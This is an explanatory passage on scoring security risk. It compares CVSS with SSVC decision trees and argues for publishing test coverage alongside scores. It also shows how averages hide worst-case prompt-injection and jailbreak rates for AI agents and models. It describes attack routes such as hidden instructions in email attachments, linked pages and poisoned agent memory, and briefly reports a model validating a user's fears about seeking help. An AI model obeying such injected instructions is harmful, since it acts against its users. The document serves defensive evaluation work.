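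The researchers deliberately picked common flaws whose metrics experts find hard to score, so experts may disagree less about a typical backlog. CVSS version 4.0 has also replaced scope, the metric with the worst results. Most participants still found CVSS useful, and one described it as bad but better than the alternatives.

The curl case shows inconsistent scoring outside a survey. Curl is a free tool for internet transfers with more than twenty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *CVSS is dead to us* (2025) that the curl security team refuses to use CVSS and instead rates flaws as low, medium, high or critical. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds CVSS scores to public vulnerability entries that lack them. In late 2024 it gave a curl flaw, CVE-2024-11053, a Critical score of 9.1. The curl team had rated the flaw low because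 an attack depends on an unusual set of circumstances. Stenberg asked CISA to lower the score at least to 5.3, and in under ninety minutes CISA changed it to 3.4 without explanation.

A wrong score of this kind spreads quickly. Stenberg describes scanners that raise an alarm whenever a product has a flaw scored above a certain level, and companies whose contracts require them to address these alarms within a fixed number of days. Some websites will keep calling the flaw critical long after the score is corrected.

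Readers who defended CVSS in the comments under *CVSS is dead to us* blamed CISA for scoring the flaw badly. They have a point, since an analyst who knew as little about curl could just as easily have chosen the wrong category. The curl team's "low" is also a single rating for billions of different installations. Stenberg answered that no single score can work for every environment and that users should set their own. On that view, people who know the code should describe the flaw, and those who run the software should decide how urgent it is.

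### How SSVC turns a flaw into an action

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) builds in this division of labour. Spring and colleagues state the principle that "decisions are not numbers" and define SSVC as a set of decision trees, in which a person answers a few questions in sequence to arrive at an action.

The first step is to identify who is deciding. Suppliers write patches, deployers install them, and coordinators pass reports between the people who find flaws and the people who fix them. Each role has its own decision tree. One company can have two roles. For example, the maker of an Android app supplies the app but deploys changes that come from Android.

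The second step is to define the piece of work, which for a deployer is one fix or protective measure on one installed version of a product.

The deployer then answers four questions:

1. **Exploitation:** is there evidence that attackers are using the flaw, or could easily start?
2. **Exposure:** how easily can attackers reach the system?
3. **Utility:** how useful is the flaw to attackers, given how far they can automate the attack and how much each target is worth?
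4. **Well-being and mission impact:** how badly could an attack hurt people or stop the organisation from doing its work?

The answers are words and are not converted into numbers. A table, typically of 30 to 100 rows, has one row for each combination of answers and lists the action to take.

| Action | Supplier | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | Do no work on a patch for now | Do nothing for now |
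| Scheduled | Write the fix during regular maintenance | Act during regular maintenance |
| Out-of-cycle | Take resources from other projects and release the fix when ready | Act at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary |
| Immediate | Use all available resources to release a fix | Use all resources, stopping normal operations if necessary |

Some answers rule out actions early. If attackers are exploiting the flaw, a deployer cannot defer. If there is no evidence of exploitation, the action is "defer" or "scheduled", or "out-of-cycle" if the impact would be very high.

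CVE-2018-14793, a flaw in Emerson's DeltaV workstations for running industrial plants, shows how the method works. Manion rated it in 2019 with an early draft of such a tree, which had five questions with three levels each and three possible actions: never, next and now. The deployer is the plant's operator. Manion found no evidence of attacks, which in SSVC would already point to defer or scheduled unless the impact were very high. Access to the flawed network service is somewhat restricted, so exposure is at the middle level. An attack could noticeably reduce the plant's capability, cause an irreversible injury or possibly a death, and lead to a serious but absorbable financial loss. These are all middle levels too, and the result under the draft was "next".

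If the operator then moves the workstation to a highly controlled network, exposure drops to the lowest level, and the flaw has the same ratings as three other DeltaV flaws that Manion marked "never". SSVC also lets a protective measure lower the priority, though Spring and colleagues warn that a firewall rule works only until someone changes it.

### Value judgements and local knowledge

Manion's examples show how a decision tree differs from an average. The totals below are simple sums of his ratings, and the draft does not use such sums.

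| Flaw | Threat | Exposure | Mission | Safety | Loss | Total | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaV, path traversal | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Never |
| Rockwell RSLinx, stack overflow | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | Next |
| DeltaV, network service | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | Next |
| Medtronic programmer, insecure update | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 9 | Next |
| GE Cimplicity, file upload | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 | Now |

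The first two flaws have equal totals, so an average would rank them together. The tree separates them because a higher safety rating does not make up for low exposure. This avoids the offsetting that critics dislike in compensatory aggregation, but it is also a value judgement. The tree assigns "never" to a flaw that could kill someone because attackers would struggle to reach it. The Medtronic flaw, in a device that programs heart implants, could cause several deaths, yet it has lower priority than a GE flaw that could cause minor injuries at most but that attackers were already exploiting.

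These choices may well be sensible. A hospital using a tree can find the row it objects to and change the action, whereas in the CVSS equation the same trade-off is hidden in the coefficients. Spring and colleagues designed their trees for organisations with a moderate tolerance for risk and tell others to adapt them. But "scheduled" at one company may then be "immediate" at another, so a customer with fifty suppliers loses the common language that CVSS was meant to provide.

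A tree also needs information that no public database holds. The deployer must know which versions it runs and where, who can reach them, and what would stop working if they failed. A small firm without an inventory of its software cannot answer the exposure question properly, but it can look up a base score in seconds.

Verbal categories do not guarantee consistent answers either. Scope in CVSS was a verbal question with only two possible answers, and Wunder's participants still split 60 to 40 on it. When CERT/CC tested SSVC informally, people who disagreed about a result were often picturing different scenarios because they had searched for different information. CERT/CC's pilot study therefore gave everyone the same scenario. That tested the wording fairly but, like Mell's study, left out the search for information, where real analysts tend to diverge.

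Spring and colleagues say that SSVC decisions should be crisp, without the overlap between bands that they see in CVSS. They base this partly on a misreading of the "acceptable deviation" of 0.5 points, which they treat as a margin of error around every score, concluding that an 8.9 is really 60% High and 40% Critical. Mell and colleagues state explicitly that the figure does not mean this. An analyst using SSVC faces a similar overlap when hesitating between "some" and "significant" exposure, and the choice can change the action.

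They have a better argument about order within a category, because three flaws marked "scheduled" have equal priority and the team can patch them in whatever order is convenient. Spring and colleagues think this loses little, citing research that found analysts' CVSS scores vary by about 1.5 to 2.5 points. The lack of order could still be a problem for a company that has a thousand flaws marked "scheduled" and time to patch only a hundred.

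Redrawing CVSS as a decision tree would not be enough to fix it. Spring and colleagues redrew the version 3.0 base score this way, and the branches ended in severity bands. SSVC differs because its trees include threats and local consequences from the start, and their branches end in actions. Nobody yet knows whether companies that follow either system suffer fewer attacks. In 2021, SSVC's designers called their trees hypotheses that needed testing before anyone could consider them fit for use.

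### From software flaws to AI agents

SSVC is designed for people who manage software vulnerabilities. OWASP is preparing a version for AI agents that would supplement the AIVSS score, whereas the critics of CVSS wanted to replace CVSS.

Parts of the method carry over easily. For the invented email agent, the model's developer is the supplier and the company is the deployer, so they have different choices. The developer can train the model to resist instructions hidden in attachments. The company can stop the agent from opening attachments, require a person to approve its replies or delay the release. Exposure is high because anyone can send the agent an email, and the impact depends on what the agent can access.

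Other parts of SSVC would need more work. It handles one piece of work at a time, and Spring and colleagues warn that there may be no reliable way to combine the results for several flaws into one recommendation. A manager releasing an agent has to make a single decision about all its attack classes. The four questions also have no obvious place for a measured attack success rate, so the email flaw, where attacks succeed 2% of the time, and the attachment flaw, where they succeed 30% of the time, could get identical answers. A decision tree for agents could include a question about the success rate, but its designers would have to set a threshold between 2% and 30% and would need to justify it as well as the managers needed to justify their 10%.

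## The case for publishing coverage with the score

Scores and decision trees both depend on test results, and the email agent's team has none for two of its five attack classes. Supporters of the third view accept that managers will keep using a single number. They want whoever publishes that number to state beside it what the testers tried, how hard they tried and what they left out. The managers would then read "5.4%, from static tests of three attack classes out of five" instead of just "5.4%".

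### What 210 safety benchmarks leave out

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that the designers of only 72 (34%) state which risks their test excludes. Most of the tests are narrow enough to need such a statement. Of the 210, 170 (81%) test only for risks defined in advance, for example with a fixed set of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new versions of a known risk, some with programs that rewrite attacks automatically. Five test for a problem that is well documented elsewhere in machine learning but rare in safety testing, such as errors on data unlike the training data. Only two look for failures that nobody had predicted.

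A fixed test of known risks is still worth running, because a company needs to know whether last year's attacks work on this year's agent. But it provides little evidence about other attacks, and the format of most benchmarks limits the evidence further. In 143 of the benchmarks (68%), each test is a single exchange with the model, which cannot reproduce a delayed attack like the one on the email agent's saved notes. And 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, which don't measure how severe a failure is.

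Designers acknowledge uncertainty somewhere for 198 benchmarks (94%), but typically in a disclaimer. Those who address it mostly check whether their judges agree, and few repeat the test or reword the prompts to see how much the score changes. Yu and colleagues warn that, because 186 benchmarks (89%) use fixed data, readers will struggle to tell a real improvement from noise unless designers also record where chance enters the results. Buyers learn nothing from a disclaimer that no test guarantees safety, because that is true of every test, but they can use a list of excluded risks to decide what to test next.

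Yu and colleagues turn their recommendations into a checklist of more than thirty items. Several of them would help a buyer directly:

- the risks that the test includes, and how the testers measured each one
- the risks and conditions it excludes, such as other languages or the use of tools
- confidence intervals, and how much the score varies when someone rewords the prompts
- the model's settings, its standing instructions and the date of access
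- whether the test covered the model alone or the whole system

They apply the checklist to AIR 2024, a benchmark built from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. The benchmark's designers did more than most by comparing their list of risks with three earlier benchmarks, the broadest of which covered 71% of it. But they tested only single exchanges, reported a refusal rate of 89% with no confidence interval, and did not say which risks the regulations and policies might have missed.

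### A coverage table for the email agent

For the email agent, most of this information fits in a table with one row for each attack class. The team added a row for voicemail because some office agents accept it.

| Attack class | Surface | Tested? | Attempts | Attacker | Safeguards | Successes | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email text | Inbox | Yes | 200 | Static | On | 4 | Nov 2026 |
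| Attachments | Attached file | Yes | 200 | Static | Off | 60 | Nov 2026 |
| Jailbreaks | Chat window | Yes | 200 | Static | On | 8 | June 2026 |
| Linked web pages | Browser | No | – | – | – | – | – |
| Saved notes | Notes | No | – | – | – | – | – |
| Voicemail | None | Not applicable: the agent has no audio input | – | – | – | – | – |

This table tells a manager several things that the 5.4% score leaves out. The team gave the test attachments directly to the agent, bypassing the company's mail filter, so the 30% success rate may overstate the danger. The jailbreak test dates from June, so if the developer replaced the underlying model in September, the 4% result describes an agent that the company no longer uses. Nobody has yet tested any surface against an adaptive attacker.

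The table also separates three situations that could otherwise all appear as a blank or a zero. "Not tested" means the team has no evidence from this agent. "Tested, no success" would be evidence, and its strength would depend on the number and quality of the attempts. "Not applicable" is a claim about the agent's design, and it would stop being true if the company added voicemail transcription. A hurried team may be tempted to mark any class that is awkward to test "not applicable", so that entry needs a reason someone else can check.

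### How an empty row should change the score

The company's weights of 60%, 10% and 30% cover only the classes it tested. To include the others, the team must guess how common they are. Suppose it expects 10% of real attacks to come through linked web pages and 5% through saved notes, with the remaining 85% divided among the tested classes as before. The tested classes then contribute 0.85 × 5.4, or 4.59 percentage points, and the total depends on how the team treats the empty rows for the untested classes.

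| Treatment of the two empty rows | Calculation | Score | Below 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 5.4 | 5.4% | Yes |
| Assume no attack would succeed | 4.59 + 0.15 × 0 | 4.6% | Yes |
| Assume they are as weak as attachments | 4.59 + 0.15 × 30 | 9.1% | Yes |
| Assume every attack would succeed | 4.59 + 0.15 × 100 | 19.6% | No |
| Withhold the total | – | None | No answer |

Leaving the rows out rewards a team for testing less. If the team had skipped attachments as well, its score would have dropped from 5.4% to 2.7%, because the calculation would have left out its worst result.

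Assuming that every untested attack succeeds removes this reward, because skipping the attachment test would raise the worst-case score from 19.6% to 25.5%. The worst case is far too pessimistic as an estimate, since hardly any class of attack succeeds every time, but it works well as the upper end of a range. The team could report that the score lies between 4.6% and 19.6%, depending on the two untested classes. The 10% threshold falls inside that range, so the tests don't show whether the agent passes. To release it, the managers would have to believe that fewer than about 36% of attacks through web pages and notes would succeed.

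A weak test can easily narrow the range. If the team tried 20 web-page attacks and none succeeded, entering a zero for that row would lower the top of the range to 9.6%, and the agent would pass. But an agent that falls for one in ten such attacks would have a 12% chance of resisting all 20. The number of attempts therefore has to appear next to the range.

Withholding the total prevents anyone from misreading it, but managers who must decide this week then have nothing to compare with their threshold. They may respond by removing web pages and notes from the list. For a release decision, publishing the range is better than withholding the total, as long as the names of the empty rows appear with it.

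### How vulnerability scores treat missing answers

The designers of software vulnerability scores have faced the same problem for two decades, and they have solved it in incompatible ways.

Allor's remark that analysts at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) assume the worst describes a written rule. Under the NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a flaw published with no details gets a score of 10.0.

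CVSS 4.0 has a standard answer, "Not Defined", for questions that a company leaves open, and its effect depends on the question. If the company has no reliable information about exploitation, the calculation assumes that attackers are already using the flaw. If the company has not rated its need to keep a system's data secret, the calculation assumes that a leak would be catastrophic. These are worst cases, so information about real threats can lower the score but never raise it. The company can replace the supplier's base answers with answers that fit its own network. If it doesn't, the base answers stand, even if they are too mild for that network. A supplier can add a rating for human safety, but this rating never changes the score, and FIRST warns that a flaw without one could still hurt people.

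A company that answers none of the optional questions therefore still gets a complete-looking number, and only the CVSS-B label reveals the gap.

A now-obsolete version of the *Common Weakness Scoring System (CWSS)* (2011), from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, gave "Unknown" a weight of 0.5 on every factor. This generally lowered the score, whereas AIVSS has a pessimistic default. For protections built into the software, a weight of 1.0 meant there were none, and 0.5 was also the weight for protections that help only indirectly. An analyst who had never looked for protections therefore gave this factor the same weight as one who had found indirect protections.

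MITRE designed the system partly for automated scanners, which can report thousands of weaknesses with very little information about each. It did not treat unknown answers as the worst case because that would have put the least understood findings at the top of the list. "Unknown" also marked a score as provisional and could prompt someone to investigate. This may be a reasonable way to sort a backlog, but it is a bad way to approve a release, because the company asking for approval could get a better score by knowing less. MITRE did keep "Unknown" separate from "Not Applicable", which removed a factor from the calculation, and the email agent's table needs the same distinction.

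### Flaws that nobody scored

The largest recent example of withholding a score comes from the National Vulnerability Database, the same database that gives unexplained flaws a 10.0. On 15 April 2026, NIST, the US standards institute that runs it, stopped trying to analyse every flaw (NIST, 2026). Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST's staff added details such as severity scores to nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. In the first three months of 2026, submissions were nearly a third higher than in the same period of 2025.

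NIST now gives priority to analysing flaws that meet its criteria for widespread impact. It lists the others as "Lowest Priority", with no analysis scheduled for the near future. It also decided to move its backlog of unanalysed flaws published before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category.

Both labels describe NIST's work queue. "Lowest Priority" is especially easy to misread because it sounds as if the flaw is minor. NIST says that such flaws may have a significant impact on the systems they affect, though they generally pose less risk across the economy. It also says that its criteria may miss some dangerous flaws, and users who find one can request an analysis by email.

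A flaw without a NIST score may still have one from the organisation that reported it, and in those cases NIST no longer routinely adds its own. The backlog contained no flaws from the government's catalogue of those that attackers are known to have exploited, because NIST had always analysed these first. An analyst can therefore infer from "Not Scheduled" that the flaw was not in that catalogue when NIST gave it that status, but not that the flaw is mild or that nobody has exploited it since.

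The change makes the database handle missing information inconsistently. When a vendor publishes a flaw without details, the flaw gets the highest possible score if an analyst reaches it, but may get no score otherwise. A company whose scanner raises an alarm only at 7.0 or above would be alerted in the first case but possibly not in the second, even though the facts about the flaw are identical. The safest setting for such a scanner is to send unscored flaws to a person.

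### Where the list of attack classes comes from

The email agent's team wrote its own list but could have started from a public one. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, among other things. MITRE's ATLAS catalogues the tactics and techniques used against AI systems, based on real incidents and demonstrations. OWASP publishes ranked lists of the main risks to applications built on language models. Using an outside list makes it harder for a team to leave out a class because it expects a bad result.

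The choice of list also determines which gaps a reader can see. In *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026) drew on OWASP's work on agents to divide the risks into seven domains: governance, output quality, tool misuse, privacy, reliability, agent behaviour and access control. They generated 120 test scenarios for each domain. The tests are broad, but the domains mostly describe what goes wrong, whereas the email agent's team listed the routes by which an attack could reach the agent. Kumar and colleagues put prompt injection under tool misuse. If the team copied their list, its tests of email text and attachments would all go in the tool-misuse row, and nobody could tell from the table that web pages had not been tested.

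Sorting attacks by how long they take reveals another gap. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) places 116 papers on a grid. The seven rows are parts of an agent and its surroundings, such as the model, the memory and the tools. The four columns range from attacks that work at once to attacks that build up over several sessions or lie hidden in the model. Seven of the 28 cells had no published defence, although researchers had already documented attacks in three of them. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested the two slowest types of attack.

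The team would therefore probably have had to write its own test to fill the empty row for saved notes, so the gap is not simply a sign of laziness. The test would have been worth writing, since Chu cites one method that planted false records in an agent's memory in 98.2% of attempts, though planting a record is only the first step towards causing harm. The survey is limited because one person sorted all the papers and the search left out most security-conference talks and company advisories, so some of the empty cells may have defences that nobody has written up in a paper.

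Chu also argues that a defence in one part of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another part. If that is right, a team should not use the result in one row to fill in an empty row next to it. For example, a filter's success at catching hidden instructions in incoming email is no evidence that the agent would detect instructions already in its notes.

### Standards for reporting AI tests

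Researchers and governments have begun to standardise what testers should disclose. For the most detailed proposal, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The proposal lists 28 questions about how a developer reports its tests for chemical and biological dangers, though some are alternatives that depend on the type of test. The questions include which version of the model the developer tested, how many times it ran the test, what result would have ruled a danger in or out, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

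One question is which safeguards were active during the test, which the email agent's table lists in its "Safeguards" column. McCaslin and colleagues warn that reporting only results obtained with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it will be once someone finds a jailbreak. Another question is whether the developer reports results under alternative conditions. For the email agent, that could mean running the attachment test with and without the mail filter.

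Outsiders can use the questions to grade a developer's report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' earlier reports with the standard. But McCaslin and colleagues stress that they assess the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a developer can give a perfect description of a poor test. The questions also cover only tests that took place, so a developer could answer all of them without listing the dangers it never tested for.

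Government guidance comes closer to recommending that list. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives outside evaluators the shared advice of nine countries and the European Union. It advises them to define what they are measuring, state the scope of the test, acknowledge what they excluded and measure the parts of a broad ability separately. The guidance does not cover attacks on safeguards or tests of agents, though it says that many of its practices also suit agents.

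NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026, describes consistent practices for AI testing as "only beginning to emerge". A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), followed in August with a four-stage method for building a test around an organisation's own goals. Tailored tests fit Khlaaf's view that each assessment is specific to one use, but they make products harder to compare because two suppliers may publish coverage tables with different rows.

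So the email agent's team can take most of its columns from STREAM and follow the International Network in requiring a list of exclusions, but it would have to combine the two itself. Some AI developers already break down their results by surface in system cards.

### Incomplete lists, gamed percentages and busy readers

Every list of attack classes is incomplete, and a tidy table could give managers more confidence than a bare number would. Yu and colleagues suggest treating a measured failure rate as a lower bound and adding a safety margin for whatever the test missed, as engineers do when they design a structure to bear more than its expected load. If the email agent's managers doubled the score to allow for unlisted attacks, it would rise to 10.8% and the agent would fail. The factor of two is hard to justify, because Yu and colleagues would base the margin on expert judgement or the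 organisation's tolerance for risk, so it would rest on opinion, as the constants in CVSS do. Using a margin at least makes the allowance visible, so managers have to say so if they reject it.

People can game coverage too if it is reported as a score. The email agent's team tested three of five applicable classes, or 60%. If it split email text into ten classes (subject lines, signatures, quoted replies and so on) and counted its existing tests towards each, its coverage would rise to 12 out of 14, or 86%, without any new attacks. The percentage also depends on who wrote the list. The 71% in the AIR 2024 comparison is an earlier benchmark's coverage of a list that AIR's designers drew up. Publishing the rows is safer than publishing a percentage, and a team that commits to a named outside list before testing has less room to adjust the list afterwards.

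Security staff may object that a list of untested classes shows attackers where to start. This worry is fair, particularly for a measured weakness such as the attachment flaw, which a company could reasonably fix before publishing the result. The worry applies less to an entry such as "web pages: not tested", since an attacker can find out that the agent opens links by sending it one. McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer leave sensitive details out of the public report, show them to an independent third party such as a government AI security institute, and print that party's statement in the report. The email agent's company could publish its table in the same way and keep the wording of successful attacks private. A small company may struggle to find an independent body willing to do this, but it doesn't need one for an internal release decision, because its own managers can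 see everything.

The demand for a single line is the hardest to answer. A short label can state some of the coverage, as CVSS-B does, and "5.4%, three of five classes, static attacks" still fits on one line. But the history of CVSS suggests that many readers will drop the label, just as nearly half of the people in Wunder's survey skipped the optional adjustments. McCaslin and colleagues expect reporting standards to benefit AI as they have benefited clinical medicine. That is plausible for experts who check one another's work, but the medical precedent is weaker evidence that standards would help a manager who has ten minutes to approve a release.

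Such a manager is more likely to consider coverage if the release rule includes it. The company could require the top of the range to be below 10%, and count a class as tested only after 200 attempts. Under that rule, the team could not release the email agent without testing linked web pages. If the team tested those pages but not the saved notes, the agent would pass only if fewer than about 4% of the web-page attacks succeeded.

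## Whether an average hides the failure that matters

Even if the email agent's team tested all five attack classes thoroughly, compensatory aggregation could still hide a bad result by offsetting it with good ones. Suppose a team tests two agents on the same five classes and weights the classes equally.

| Attack class | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Email text | 12% | 0% |
| Attachments | 12% | 60% |
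| Jailbreaks | 12% | 0% |
| Linked web pages | 12% | 0% |
| Saved notes | 12% | 0% |
| **Average** | **12%** | **12%** |

Agent A is somewhat weak against all five classes of attack, while Agent B resists four and is broken by the fifth. Which one is more dangerous depends on whether someone is trying to make it fail.

### Attackers choose where to strike

An attacker who knows about Agent B's weakness will send only attachments. Each attempt works 60% of the time, so if attempts are independent, five of them give a 99% chance of at least one success. Against Agent A, all classes work equally well, and five attempts give a 47% chance. An attacker who knows nothing about either agent can try each class once, which succeeds at least once 60% of the time against Agent B and 47% of the time against Agent A.

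The difference shrinks if the attacker is patient. With 25 attempts spread evenly over the classes, the chance of success is 96% against Agent A and 99% against Agent B. But the two agents would still need different repairs, and a manager who saw only "12%" for both would not know that. The company can protect Agent B from every attack in the test by stopping it from opening attachments, whereas no single restriction would do much for Agent A.

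Suppose the same percentages are error rates on five kinds of ordinary office task, and nobody is trying to cause a failure. The number of failures depends on how often staff assign each kind. If they assign all five equally often, both agents make about 120 mistakes in 1,000 tasks. If only one task in a hundred is the kind Agent B handles badly, Agent B makes about 6 mistakes and Agent A still makes 120. A manager who looked only at the worst result would reject Agent B, even though it makes fewer mistakes.

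Weights based on use are fairly safe for accidents because staff don't send an agent more invoices when it handles invoices badly. Attackers, however, do send more of the attacks that work. The email agent's score of 5.4% relied on a guess that 10% of attacks would come through attachments, where 30% of attempts succeed. If attackers noticed this and switched from email text to attachments, the score would rise without any change to the agent. It would exceed the managers' 10% limit once attachments made up about 26% of attacks, and would reach 13.8% if they made up 40%.

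A person who wants help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack, and doesn't care which model provides it, will pick whichever of the four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is cheapest to break. A government worried about this person should therefore look at the lowest cost rather than the average. But a company's own risk depends on the weaknesses of the model it has already chosen.

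### When an average is the right summary

An average weighted by use is the right summary if nobody is trying to make the system fail, the weights match the real mix of uses, and all failures are about equally harmful. It also matters who the failures affect. A translation tool that works perfectly in 19 languages and never works in a twentieth has a 95% success rate if people use all twenty equally, but it is useless to people who need the twentieth.

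Averages are also less sensitive to chance than worst results. Suppose a team tests 30 attack classes with 20 attempts each, and the true success rate is 5% in every class. There is about a 90% chance that at least one class will show a rate of 15% or more. The more classes the team tests, the worse its worst result will tend to look, so a rule based only on that result penalises thorough testing. The team can reduce this problem by retesting the worst class before anyone acts on the result.

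Reports used for security decisions should therefore show the score for the worst class next to the average, based on enough attempts to be credible. Some AI developers' safety frameworks go further and let the result in one dangerous category determine the decision.

### Thirty jailbreaks and one mean

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide a real example in *Jailbreak Foundry*. They rebuilt 30 published jailbreaks and ran them against ten models, using the same harmful requests and the same AI judge throughout.

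| Model | Mean success rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.13% | 0% (15 attacks) | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% (6 attacks) | 94% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% |

GPT-OSS-120B looks about three times as resistant as GPT-5.1 when judged by its mean, but an attacker who can choose among the 30 attacks would have an excellent chance of succeeding against either. Fang and colleagues conclude that a single robustness score can conceal serious weaknesses. The mean is much more informative for GPT-3.5-Turbo, because every attack worked against it at least half the time.

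Two of the 30 attacks account for nearly half of GPT-OSS-120B's mean attack success rate. They succeeded 82% and 51.1% of the time, while the other 28 averaged 5%. A tester who picked ten of the attacks at random would have had a 44% chance of missing both of the strong ones. A tester who missed both would probably have reported a rate of around 5% and seen no sign of a serious problem.

Testers can't solve this problem by finding the most effective attacks on one model and using only those on the next. One attack succeeded 94% of the time against GPT-5.1, every time against Qwen3-14B, and never against GPT-OSS-120B.

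The mean also weights all 30 attacks equally, although there is no evidence that real attackers use them equally often. Four of the papers behind the test supplied two attacks each, so a weakness to one paper's method can count twice. The two most successful attacks on GPT-5.1, at 94% and 90%, came from the same paper. Developers have since replaced these models with stronger ones, so the results are better evidence about averages than about the safety of current systems.

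### One model on three surfaces

Results can differ just as much between surfaces. Anthropic's February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 reports prompt injection results separately for coding, computer use (where the model operates a graphical interface) and web browsing.

| Surface | Without safeguards | With safeguards | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0% | 0% | At least one of 200 attempts works |
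| Computer use | 78.6% | 57.1% | At least one of 200 attempts works |
| Browser | 2.06% | 0.77% | At least one of 10 attempts works |

The browser test with safeguards used the model's standard setting. The rest of these tests used extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before acting.

Without safeguards, the simple average across the three surfaces would be about 27%, which is far from the result on any of them. It would also combine tests that allowed 200 attempts with one that allowed ten. The average would overstate the risk for a firm that uses the model only to write code and greatly understate it for a firm that lets the model operate its staff's desktops.

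The computer-use figures need some caution. On a single attempt, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards and 9.7% with them. The sample also seems to have been small. The figures of 78.6% and 57.1% equal 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use test had 14 scenarios. If this test did too, attacks succeeded in three fewer scenarios with safeguards. Anthropic adds that real success rates would probably be lower, because it gave a strong attacker simplified scenarios in which the model could always find the hidden instructions.

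The tests also differed in difficulty. Anthropic introduced a stronger computer-use attacker because the previous Claude model had already reached 0% against the earlier one. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking also scored 0% against that earlier attacker. Some of the gap between coding and computer use may therefore come from differences in attacker strength, and the zero for coding applies only to the attacker used in that test.

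### How weights can reverse a ranking

When two models are weak in different places, the choice of weights can decide which one looks safer. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) has the data to compare that model with Claude Sonnet 5 in this way. The first three rows below give the share of all prompt injection attempts that succeeded with thinking on and without filters for injected instructions. The last two rows apply the weights of two invented firms to those rates.

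| Surface or mix | Fable 5.1 | Sonnet 5 | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 9.26% | 0.30% | Sonnet 5 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 2.25% | Fable 5.1 |
| Browser | 2.64% | 0.28% | Sonnet 5 |
| Software firm: 80% coding, 10% computer use, 10% browser | 7.68% | 0.49% | Sonnet 5 |
| Back office: 80% computer use, 20% browser | 0.58% | 1.86% | Fable 5.1 |

Neither firm has made a mistake, because they use the model differently and a published ranking could suit only one of them. For a firm that uses the model only for coding and computer use, the order changes when coding makes up about a fifth of the total. The filters lower most of the rates but don't change the order on these two surfaces.

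Even the rate for a single surface can combine results from different models. When one of Anthropic's safety filters blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests itself, and no attack succeeded in any of them. The 9.26% rate is still the relevant figure for a customer, who would get the same substitution, but it is weak evidence of how well Fable 5.1 itself resists such attacks.

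Scores can also contain weights that nobody deliberately chose. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, counting an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. Across the two attack types he used on every model, Opus 4.8 looks safer overall, with a success rate of 5.76% compared with 8.19% for Fable 5.1. But attacks succeeded more often against Opus 4.8 than Fable 5.1 in cybersecurity (9.24% versus 1.17%) and child safety (10.78% versus 5.02%).

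These two categories get about 19% of the weight, matching their share of the requests in the test. If a reader gave them more than about 40%, Fable 5.1 would come out ahead. The largest category has roughly five times as many requests as the smallest because the test set follows the distribution of documented kinds of harm, which may not match a reader's view of which harms matter most.

Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other models, which may explain some of Fable 5.1's worse overall result. But a stronger attacker wouldn't explain why Fable 5.1 did better in cybersecurity and child safety, so the two models probably have different weak spots. The tests also left out the safeguards that surround the models in real products.

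Weights matter much less when one model is better in almost every category. Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, had an overall rate of 2.72% and did better than Fable 5.1 in nine of the ten categories. In the tenth, child safety, it was behind by only 0.13 percentage points. Nearly any set of weights would rank Fable 5 first, so an average is a safe way to rank these two models, apart from the doubt about the attacker.

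Breaking results down by category may not be enough to find the worst failure. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 45.6% of the time on requests about psychological manipulation, but the rate for the category containing that subcategory was 9.51%. Franco divides the ten categories into 55 subcategories, and the smallest has only 28 requests, so chance can again produce a bad result. A sensible breakdown has separate rows for things that an attacker could choose between, or that affect different people, as long as the team can test each row properly.

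### Single requests and long conversations

An average can mislead even without an attacker, if the failures fall on a few people who are badly exposed to them. Anthropic tested how Fable 5.1 responds when a user may be at risk of suicide or self-harm, both with and without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message).

| Test | Without a system prompt | With the consumer app's prompt |
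|---|---|---|
| Single requests: harmless responses | 99.30% (±0.34) | 100% |
| Long conversations: appropriate throughout | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |

The two rows use different rubrics. The first counts responses that did not help with the harm. In the second, another AI model plays the user over several turns, and a conversation passes only if Fable 5.1 behaves appropriately throughout. The 39-point gap therefore does not measure how much less safe the model becomes as a conversation goes on. Anthropic's reviewers found, for instance, that the model sometimes validated a user's fears about seeking help, but in replies that discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support.

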